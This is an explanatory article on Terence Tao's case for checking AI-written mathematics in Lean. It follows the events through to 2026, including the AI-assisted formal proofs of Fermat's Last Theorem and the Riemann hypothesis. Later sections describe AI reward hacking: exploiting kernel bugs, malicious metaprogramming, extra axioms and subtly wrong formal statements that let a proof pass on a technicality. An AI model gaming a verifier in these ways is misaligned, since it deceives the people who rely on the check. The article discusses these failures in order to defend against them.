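# Terence Tao on formal verification as the way to trust AI in mathematics

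## Why does Tao think a proof checker can make an unreliable AI useful?

Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has worked on subjects ranging from prime numbers to the equations of fluid flow. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Since 2023 he has become a leading advocate of proofs that a computer can check.

Much of that advocacy concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A proof that an LLM writes in fluent prose and formulas can be wrong. Tao proposes having the model write in a precise computer language instead, so that a program called a proof assistant can check every step. He uses Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. A model that fails most of the time can still be useful, provided that Lean catches the failures.

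### The smell of a bad proof

Experienced mathematicians usually form an impression of a proof before checking it, which Klowden and Tao (2026) call a "smell" in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. People with poor mathematical intuition tend to write proofs with visible faults, and specialists learn to notice these early. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once published a list of ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong. A proof smells good when the reader can see where the difficulty lies, which step overcomes it and which steps are routine. If such a proof has a misplaced minus sign, the reader can see how to repair it. Papers in some fields now run past a hundred pages, and referees check every line of only the most important ones, so referees rely heavily on smell.

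An LLM's proof can look correct even when its reasoning is wrong, because developers train LLMs to produce text that resembles correct human proofs as closely as possible. Klowden and Tao describe AI-generated mathematics that looks flawless but contains mistakes as basic as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. Human students unlearn that mistake early, and it can leave the whole argument beyond repair. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao observed that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and that AI "has broken that signal". He also complained, in a February 2026 interview with The Atlantic quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026), that an AI usually gives no good indication of how confident it is in an answer.

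Tao thinks mathematicians can still use unreliable AI systems, because the errors come mixed with useful work. *Machine assisted proof* (Tao, 2024) recounts two results from other researchers' tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model produced a complete and correct proof for a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad that was not in its training data. When asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, it gave the answer 120, followed by a step-by-step justification that arrived at 92, the right answer, and an explanation that the discrepancy was a "typo".

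Tao's own experiments were similar. He once asked GPT-4 how to prove a combinatorial identity and got back ideas he had already considered, some generic advice, and one technique he had overlooked, generating functions, which solved the problem fairly readily. He could pick out the good suggestion because he is an expert, and he noted that a novice would probably have found the list of little use. This leaves open whether something other than an expert's judgement can identify the good suggestions.

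### How Lean checks a proof

Work in Lean begins with a formal statement, which is the theorem in Lean's own language. Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean first needs a definition of "even", and Lean's *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of the official textbook, supplies the usual one: a number is even if it equals 2 times some other number. With slightly different names from the textbook's, the definition and the theorem look like this:

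```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n)
```

`Nat` means the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ∃ means "there exists". The labels `hm` and `hn` name the assumptions that m is even and that n is even. The statement to prove comes after the last colon.

Since m and n are even, the proof can start with numbers j and k such that m = 2j and n = 2k. To show that m + n is even, the author has to give a number whose double is m + n, and gives j + k. The last step is to show that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which follows from a basic law of arithmetic already proved in Lean's library. Each step corresponds to a piece of code. If the author had given j × k instead, the last step would have required 2j + 2k to equal 2jk, which is false in general, and the proof would have failed there.

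The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then accepts or rejects the finished proof as a proof of that statement. It has about 8,000 lines of code, according to *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). A great deal of other software surrounds it, including "tactics" that search for routine steps so that the author doesn't have to write them out. None of this software has to be reliable, because the kernel still checks whatever it produces. Most authors also build on Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, which held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions by the end of March 2026.

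The claim that every odd number above 1 is prime holds for 3, 5 and 7 but fails at 9, which is 3 × 3. An LLM could still write a page of plausible argument for it. The kernel accepts the claim only if valid steps lead from "n is odd and greater than 1" to "n is prime" for every n. No such steps exist, so any attempted proof has a gap, and Lean reports an error.

Rejection alone doesn't show that a claim is false, because Lean also rejects a botched proof of a true theorem. To show that this claim is false, someone would state the opposite, that some odd number above 1 is not prime, and give 9 and its factors as the proof, which Lean would accept. Lean can work out the answer itself for very simple statements. In an example from the Lean reference manual, an automatic procedure asked to prove 1 ≠ 1 reports that the proposition is false.

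### Moving trust from the author to the checker

In Tao's argument, an LLM produces many candidate proofs, most of which may be wrong. A wrong proof in Lean contains at least one step that the kernel cannot verify, so the kernel rejects it. The proofs that pass are correct proofs of their formal statements, however complicated or unreliable the search that produced them. Readers therefore need to trust the kernel instead of the author, and the kernel is small and stays the same from one proof to the next. Freer and Subramanian compare this with cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another, who has no reason to trust the first, checks it.

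Tao first wanted proof checkers for collaborations between people. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* traces the idea to the Polymath Project, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers started in 2009. Anyone could help solve a problem in the comments of a blog, and Tao took part and led some of the later rounds. More contributors meant more mistakes, and a moderator had to check everything by hand. On a panel in 2014, Tao predicted collaborations of hundreds of mathematicians with computers checking their work, an idea the other panellists thought preposterous.

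Nine years later he tried it. In November 2023 he and three co-authors, including Gowers, finished a 33-page proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers with unusually few different pairwise sums. Tao then invited volunteers to formalize the proof, which means translating it into Lean. He split the argument into lemmas of about five lines each, and some 20 people, many of whom had never worked together, finished the job in three weeks. "You don't need to trust them," he explained in Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’* (2024), because they upload code and Lean verifies it. Lean can check an LLM's code in the same way, so mathematicians don't need to trust the LLM either.

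An example with invented figures shows how much the checker matters. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proofs, of which 20 are correct. A human reader accepts all 20, but also accepts 5% of the 980 wrong ones, which is 49. Only 29% of the 69 accepted proofs are correct. With a check that lets through only 0.1% of the wrong proofs, about one is accepted alongside the 20 correct ones, so about 95% of the accepted proofs are correct even though the AI system has not improved.

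In general, if a fraction p of the proofs are correct and the check passes a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

When p is small, the share of accepted proofs that are correct depends almost entirely on f. For that share to reach 95% with a reader who accepts 5% of wrong proofs, the system would have to get about 490 proofs in 1,000 right instead of 20. This is also why the loss of smell is so damaging, since it raises f just as LLMs are giving readers large numbers of proofs for which p is low. The check cannot increase the number of correct proofs beyond 20, and somebody still has to pay for the 980 failures. The calculation also assumes that every correct proof arrives in a form Lean can read.

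### The position from 2023 to 2026

Over three years, Tao's view of the models changed a good deal, and he grew more insistent on checking them. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, an essay of 12 June 2023, he already warned that the stylistic signals he used to "smell out" a hopeless argument were of little use with LLMs, and that their arguments had to be read line by line. In the same essay he made his best-known forecast, that the AI of 2026 or so would, if used properly, be "a trustworthy co-author" in mathematics and many other fields. He was forecasting this for AI combined with other tools, not for an LLM working alone, and he listed formal proof verifiers first among those tools, ahead of internet search and software for symbolic mathematics.

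By the time of the 2024 interview, Tao had learned Lean and run the Freiman–Ruzsa project. The interviewer told him that two AI researchers expected machines to surpass every human at finding proofs within two or three years. Tao thought this was "a little bit aggressive" and predicted that in three years there would be a good "co-pilot" that could try a step the mathematician believes but can't quite prove. He said that of ten connections between fields an AI might suggest, perhaps one was interesting. He also imagined explaining a proof to a GPT model that would formalize it in Lean as he spoke.

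Tao turned this into a design in *Machine assisted proof*, which he completed in June 2024. The article opened the January 2025 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, which Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs* took as a sign of how much attention the society felt it had to pay to AI. Tao proposed combining tools so that each makes up for the weaknesses of another. Proof assistants would filter out the nonsense that LLMs "hallucinate", and LLMs would take over the tedious parts of formalization. If the LLM has to write in Lean, the checker can also send it error messages as feedback for another attempt. At that stage, he wrote, the combination seemed suitable for short proofs of simple statements.

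In a December 2025 Mastodon post, *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI is within reach*, Tao argued that AI tools were acquiring "artificial general cleverness", by which he meant an ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These means may be random, fallible or impossible to interpret, and he would not call the result intelligence. But he wrote that such tools can succeed at a widening range of tasks, particularly when stringent verification filters out the wrong approaches. The generator in his argument needs this kind of cleverness but does not need understanding.

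Tao's opinion of the models had risen further by 4 March 2026, when he spoke at a meeting that OpenAI held with UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics. Nicholson (2026) reported his remarks in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*, written for OpenAI, which has an interest in them. In September 2024 Tao had compared an OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", but he now judged that AI in mathematics and theoretical physics "saves more time than it wastes", mostly through literature searches, code, plots and quick tests of ideas. According to the same account, he also warned that AI can produce polished arguments that hide the weak step, and he recommended Lean as the remedy.

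Better models had, if anything, made verification more urgent. In a March 2026 interview with Patel, *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, Tao said that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, leaving verification as the bottleneck. Human reviewers were already struggling with the volume. Without an equal amount of verification, he said, "it's slop". His paper with Klowden, from the same month, advises against trusting AI with work that people or automated tools cannot verify.

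In his shortest statement of the argument, Tao told Live Science that forcing AI to produce its output in a formally verified language "in principle, solves most of the problem" of proofs that are convincing but wrong. His other writings suggest why he qualified the claim with "in principle" and "most."

The main practical obstacle to formal checking is the effort of formalizing a proof. Tao's first Lean project, in October 2023, was a ten-page proof that he expected to formalize in a week. It took nearly a month, according to Hartnett, partly because Lean required a justification even for the fact that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. In 2024 Tao estimated that writing a formal proof was about 20 times as hard as writing an ordinary one. Klowden and Tao estimated in March 2026 that formalizing a proof typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it, which they considered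 still too tedious for routine use. Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to bringing the ratio below one, with AI doing much of the translation. Freer and Subramanian note that projects at the frontier of research also often have to add material to Mathlib before they can even state their theorem.

The word "most" allows for errors the kernel cannot catch. The formal statement may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind, and the kernel itself can contain a fault, like the one Lean (2026) fixed in its 28 July release. In 2024, Tao wrote that such failures were unlikely, especially if the formal proof closely follows a human one. But a proof that an AI finds by itself may have no human proof to follow, and Tao told Live Science that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it.

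## What has happened when AI systems were paired with Lean?

Tao's first two large collaborations in Lean made little use of LLMs. They tested the more basic claim in his argument that mathematicians can trust a proof assembled by strangers and by programs of unknown quality as long as Lean checks it.

### Two projects with little AI

In late 2023, Tao and some 20 volunteers formalized the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, under which a set with unusually few sums must have a simple structure. Let A be a collection of strings of 0s and 1s, all of the same length, and add two strings position by position with the rule 1 + 1 = 0. If adding every pair in A gives at most K times as many strings as A contains, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subgroup no larger than A are enough to cover A. Lean checked the full argument. People wrote the code, with no significant help from LLMs.

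The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in September 2024, aimed to determine which algebraic laws imply which others. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, as rock, paper, scissors shows. If x ∗ y means the winner of x against y, then x ∗ y = y ∗ x, because the order of the players makes no difference. But (rock ∗ paper) ∗ scissors is scissors, while rock ∗ (paper ∗ scissors) is rock, so the operation is not associative.

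The project compared each of the 4,694 simplest laws with every other, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Tao and his co-authors report in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) that they answered all of them and checked the answers in Lean. More than 20 people contributed. Conventional theorem-proving programs and computer searches settled most of the pairs, people worked on the hard ones, and LLMs mainly helped write code.

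### The Erdős problems

A better test of LLMs came from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. A public website lists about 1,100 of them, some obscure and some famous. According to Lean's timeline, problem 707 was resolved in October 2025 by a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, meaning that a person described what was wanted and an AI wrote the code.

By March 2026, mathematicians had solved about 50 of the problems with various kinds of AI help. That is nearly 5% of the list, but the total combines the successes of many people using many systems. Systematic sweeps, in which an AI system tries one problem after another, solved only 1% to 2%. At that rate, a sweep of the whole list would produce 11 to 22 solutions and more than 1,000 failures, many of which can look like proofs.

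Finding the correct proofs among so many attempts requires a very reliable filter, even when all the attempts are at a single problem. If a system has a 1% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct proof in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The human reader in the earlier example, who accepts 5% of wrong proofs, would also accept about five wrong proofs in those 100 attempts, and more if the system kept trying. If a checker accepts no wrong proofs, the first proof it accepts solves the problem. Extra attempts help less in practice than in this calculation, because a system that can't solve a problem on the first attempt often still can't on the hundredth.

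### The falling cost of formalization

When an LLM finds a proof in ordinary prose, someone still has to translate it into Lean before Lean can check it. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that this takes five to ten times the effort of writing the proof, given that AI could not yet translate dependably. In May, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was "riddled with errors", according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI in mathematics.

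Tao saw the change that summer in one of his own projects, the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network (IEANTN). The project, based at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, is moving the tedious numerical estimates of one branch of number theory into Lean. On 21 June 2026 he reported on Mastodon that for the past few weeks AI had been finishing almost every task within hours of his issuing it. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, a commentary on his post, adds that volunteers fluent in both Lean and number theory had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks. The AI's proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones and full of redundant code. Reading and organizing them had become the bottleneck.

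Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem was a far bigger job. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a community effort to formalize a proof since 2024. On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had finished a formal proof first, working largely autonomously for 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

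Buzzard congratulated the company the same day in his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026). He explained that Claude had followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, whereas he was formalizing a more modern proof. Claude was therefore translating mathematics that specialists had understood for three decades, but Buzzard expected AI to formalize new research "on the fly" soon.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how, two months later, a team of 1,000 copies of a newer Claude model reproduced the formal proof in 30 hours. That is almost nine times faster than the 11-day September run, but it may not have taken less computation, because the September run used only dozens of agents. Fifty agents working for 11 days would use about 13,000 agent-hours, and 1,000 agents working for 30 hours would use 30,000.

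Some researchers had started to wait for Lean to verify their results before publishing them. In early September, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released three results on the equations of fluid flow, with significant AI input. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that they held back a fourth because Lean had not finished verifying it. On Mastodon, Tao (2026) called the work "a remarkable achievement". Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him by phone, which Tao found "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities".

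OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, only about a third of them with formal proofs. The release prompted calls to formalize all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) were sympathetic to the goal but thought a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage.

Much of the older literature followed within weeks. In early November the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. By 10 November there was also a Lean proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which states that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott had claimed a proof in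 2013, but it had problems at first and eventually grew to more than 500 pages. Human readers had struggled for years to check both arguments.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

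Alpöge wrote that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" problem and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. He said Claude then took over much of the technical work, partly in areas where he has little mastery, and "far outpaced me near the finish line." For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested linking about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, a number Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

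He released 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. A written version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it obviously inappropriate to post unreadable "slop" about mathematics he had not yet mastered himself. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the Lean code is probably longer than all the Lean code ever written by humans. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take 197 days. Referees also had no prose from which to get an intuitive sense of whether the argument was sound.

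### How a proof too long to read came to be accepted

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes them: Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it exploit a fault in Lean's kernel? The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib worked through these questions in about a day. Because Buzzard had published the questions beforehand, nobody could suspect that they had been fitted to the proof.

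The formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros, then the real part of s is 1/2. This is short enough for a person to read. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write their own statement, so readers did not have to trust them to state the hypothesis correctly.

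Dozens of people then compiled the code. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 files by the afternoon of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also lists the axioms the theorems depend on. An author can skip a hard step by declaring it an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms, so no step was skipped this way.

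The 17 million lines could still have proved a different statement under the right name, for instance by changing a definition so that the hypothesis became trivial. To rule this out, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code. Two independent programs compared that statement with the theorem he had proved, and both found an exact match.

For the last question, the volunteers exported the proof to a plain data file, about 62 gigabytes when unpacked, and gave it to several checkers besides Lean's own. Using this file kept any malicious code in the original from reaching the checkers. Different programmers had written the checkers in different languages, so a fault in one was unlikely to appear in the others. One checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. Con-leche's creator, Breitner, writes in *Riemann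 con leche* (2026) that he had only just finished it when the proof appeared. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, it cannot accept a false theorem.

An older version of the checker con-leche could not process the file because it didn't support one of the file's definitions, and another checker, lean4lean, timed out on five files until Sutherland raised the limit. No checker rejected the proof. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that it was correct.

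Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reached the same verdict that day on his university's computers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he compiled every file, listed the axioms, ran each file through Lean's kernel again and had nanoda check the roughly 1.5 million definitions and theorems. He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the company's AI helped to check the company's proof. Readers don't have to trust Claude's account of the results, because both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the checks. Sutherland's instructions require only Lean and a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory.

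A traditional proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it a year earlier than planned, as a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the manuscript. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil noted that readers had used AI models to find problems in the argument. The draft was unfinished, so this is hardly a fair comparison, but it shows how much longer human readers can take to check a far shorter text.

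### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument quickly. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rewriting a long proof on paper can introduce new mistakes, so referees have to check it again. Here the theorem statements stayed identical, so the volunteers could rerun the same checks. Rubinstein reran them on the shorter edition the next day, and six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

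Tao commented on the proof the day it was released, before the Lean community certified it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well "digested" they were, meaning how far people had understood and explained them, and put the "(enormous) Lean-only proof" last. He expected its digestion to take some time, though he thought having a human author to talk to would help.

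In March 2026, Tao expected people working with AI to do better on problems of this kind than AI alone. Alpöge's proof fits that expectation because he chose the approach and steered Claude towards it, although Claude did an increasing share of the work. OpenAI's October release is evidence against it. According to the Quanta Magazine coverage that Torres summarizes, most of the release's 377 results came from a single prompt, which leaves little room for a human partner. The two companies used different models on different problems, so the comparison cannot show how much Alpöge's guidance added.

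## What does a passed check not guarantee?

A passed check can mislead if the formal statement is wrong or if Lean itself has a bug. Mathematicians can also learn very little from a correct proof of the right statement, a worry that came to dominate Tao's talks in 2026.

### Proving the wrong statement

Klowden and Tao illustrate the danger of a misstatement with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is usually stated for natural numbers, and mathematicians reading it take for granted that these start at 1. In Lean they start at 0, so a literal translation goes wrong:

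```
theorem flt_literal (n a b c : Nat) (hn : n > 2) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system working from this version could produce a formally certified proof that Fermat was mistaken. The correct version needs three more assumptions:

```
theorem flt (n a b c : Nat) (hn : n > 2)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

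Nobody would believe a one-line refutation of Fermat, so someone would soon notice this mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the second version also accidentally included the assumption that n is less than 3. No whole number lies between 2 and 3, so there would be no cases to check. Lean would accept a very short proof, and the last line would still look like Fermat's Last Theorem.

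Trying to prove a statement can reveal that it is false, as Tao noted in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, his keynote on 2 May 2026 at Stanford's *Future of Mathematics Symposium*. According to an anonymous transcript of the talk, an AI working on a lemma sometimes reports a counterexample that turns out to be caused by an error in the formalization. An error that makes the statement too easy gives no such warning.

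Tao posted a warning on Mastodon in February 2026, when a group of mathematicians was about to reveal its solutions to ten problems it had posted as a public challenge. He expected many AI-generated proofs, "both trustworthy and dubious". He wrote that a Lean formalization can provide "extremely high confidence" when people use it correctly, but that the certificate may be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI produced it without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof may add axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It may rely on malicious metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes the file and tampers with the result. Or the formal statement may contain a subtle error that lets the AI prove it on a technicality, a particular risk if the AI also wrote the statement.

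Software can catch most of the cheating. For proofs that may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It checks that the submitted code proves exactly what a trusted copy of the statement says, using only permitted axioms. The kernel then checks the proof again, separately from any code that came with it.

Comparator cannot check whether the trusted copy has the intended meaning. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, told the Stanford symposium that "this is still going to be a human activity", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026). This reading is much less work than reading the proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, compared with three for the statement.

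The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to read because Mathlib already contained it, but new research often needs new definitions. At the same symposium, Kevin Buzzard said that much of mathematics is still missing from the formal libraries, and worried that AI would formalize definitions incorrectly. Klowden and Tao add that somebody could in theory "hack" mathematics by subtly altering a key definition in Mathlib. Every proof that used the definition would still pass, but some would no longer mean what their readers thought.

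### Faults in the checker

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and gets a reward for those that pass a test. If the test is whether Lean accepts a proof, a model that exploits a fault in Lean earns the same reward as one that finds a valid proof. Tao told Patel in March 2026 that proof assistants must have no backdoors, "because reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors". The earlier calculation about 1,000 AI-written proofs assumed that a fixed fraction of wrong ones gets past the checker, but training a model against the checker could raise that fraction.

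That same month Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for such faults. He obtained seven proofs of "False" in Rocq, another proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. False is a statement that should have no proof. If it has one, every other statement can be proved from it, whether true or not.

Other people found faults in Lean's kernel in July. Patrick Hulin discovered one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A release on 22 July fixed it (Lean, 2026). The bug did not affect people who used comparator. Exploiting it required running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and such a program could already make Lean accept a bad proof in more direct ways.

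The next bug let Lean accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, made with AI assistance, on 25 July.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by the forum user skybrian, contains long extracts from the Lean developers' postmortem. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

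This bug could get past comparator as well. The disproof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because that version had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its author had modelled that part on the official code.

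A second checker helps only to the extent that its faults differ from those of the first. Suppose two checkers each let through one wrong proof in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, one wrong proof in a million gets past both. If one checker copies the other, the second check adds nothing. The one-in-a-million figure is too optimistic when a person or AI system is deliberately looking for a proof that exploits faults in both.

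The best defence so far is to use many checkers and keep them up to date. In slides from June, Lean's developers listed several independent kernels and a public site where anyone can submit another, on the grounds that disagreements between kernels reveal bugs (Lean, 2026). After the Collatz case they promised to invest in more kernels, and on 21 August they made further kernel fixes (Lean, 2026). They now warn that some kernel bugs also affect comparator unless users add an external checker such as nanoda. The volunteers who checked the Riemann hypothesis proof in November used several checkers.

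Software outside the kernel can also mislead people. On 9 September, five days after Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean 4.33.1 displayed this nonsensical joke "proof" with blue check marks because of a fault in a low-level function for handling text. The company had come across the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers patched it in the next version. A check mark on the screen is therefore weaker evidence than the full set of checks that volunteers ran on the Riemann proof.

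Lean is not unusually fragile. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post on the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Both of the July bugs required metaprogramming, so a mathematician writing ordinary Lean code would not have run into either by accident.

A disproof of a famous conjecture like Collatz attracts suspicion at once. Klowden and Tao observe that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with minimal checking, so a false lemma that everyone expected to be true might have lasted much longer than the fake Collatz disproof did.

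### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Besides giving the logic of a proof, human authors usually explain why the method works, where else it might apply and how they came to try it. Training an AI only for formal correctness doesn't encourage it to supply these explanations, and Klowden and Tao expect such an AI to produce "odorless" proofs. These may look well written and pass every formal test, yet give much less insight than a reader would expect. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs that passed verification in Lean but contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

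In his Stanford keynote, Tao divided the work on a problem into three stages: generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digestion means working out the main ideas, connecting them to earlier mathematics, and seeing how someone might have found the proof and what to ask next. Until about 2025, people did most of the work at all three stages, and someone who spent months finding a proof had usually digested much of it by the end. AI has since made generation and verification much faster, but digestion, he said, "has not budged". Tao called the result "proof indigestion" and said that a proof nobody understands is only two-thirds of a proof. In his view, a problem is solved when someone can give a talk on the solution and take questions, a remark that The Stanford Daily also reported.

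Tao gave the example of a correct ten-page solution that Liam Price and a GPT model produced for an Erdős problem. One of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a standard result about prime numbers. A human author would have cited the theorem by name, but the AI's text proved it from scratch without naming it. This made a small, familiar step look like a central part of the argument.

The Erdős website had about 20 AI-assisted solutions waiting for assessment at the time, up from the usual one or two. Many submitters noted that they had no time to check the details. Requiring a Lean proof with every submission would eliminate most of the wrong ones, but Tao expected a flood of formalized proofs to follow, which people would still have to digest.

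An audience member asked Tao whether human feedback could train an AI to digest proofs, and his short answer was no. A model trained that way might produce papers that appear to explain a proof but stress the wrong parts. Readers might then be worse off than with no explanation.

Tao distinguished two kinds of formalization. In "merely true" formalization, the only aim is to confirm the theorem, however ugly the code, and he thought existing AI tools were suitable for that. In "multi-objective" formalization, the code should also be readable, reusable and compatible with other people's work. There he wanted humans to stay in charge and give the AI only narrow tasks.

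A messy formal proof can get in the way of a clear one. Tao asked his audience to imagine an AI that formalized the classification of finite simple groups in a million lines of tangled code. Mathematicians would learn only that the theorem is true. Few volunteers would then want to write a clean version, because mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever is first.

Six months later, Axiom Math formalized the classification. The result was more informative than the one Tao had imagined because it also revealed errors in the published papers. A good test of his prediction about incentives is whether anyone will now write a version for people to learn from.

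Tao had been more relaxed in March, when Patel asked him about an incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He replied that once a proof is in Lean, people can study each lemma separately, remove parts to see which ones matter, and have other AI systems tidy it up. Events in November partly supported his view, since a far shorter version of the Riemann proof appeared within five days. But a shorter proof may still be hard to understand, and this one takes 21 hours to read at one line per second.

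Mathematicians have made sense of difficult proofs before. A questioner at Stanford mentioned Szemerédi's theorem, a result about patterns in sets of whole numbers, whose first proof was complicated and opaque. Mathematicians later found more illuminating proofs and celebrated them even though the theorem was no longer new. Tao agreed with the comparison but worried that if AI produces 10 or 100 results of that difficulty, there may not be enough people able to do the same for each.

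### Can a computer check justify a theorem?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof should be something a mathematician can survey, and that people who accept a theorem because of a computer run are relying on a kind of experiment. He was writing about the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Its proof relied on a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. His objection applies to Lean as well. On this view, a passed check is good evidence that a theorem is true, but it does not supply a mathematical justification.

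A common reply is that human mathematics doesn't meet this standard either. Mathematicians relied on the classification of finite simple groups for decades, even though no single person had fully understood it. They trusted colleagues for the parts they had not read, much as Lean users trust a program.

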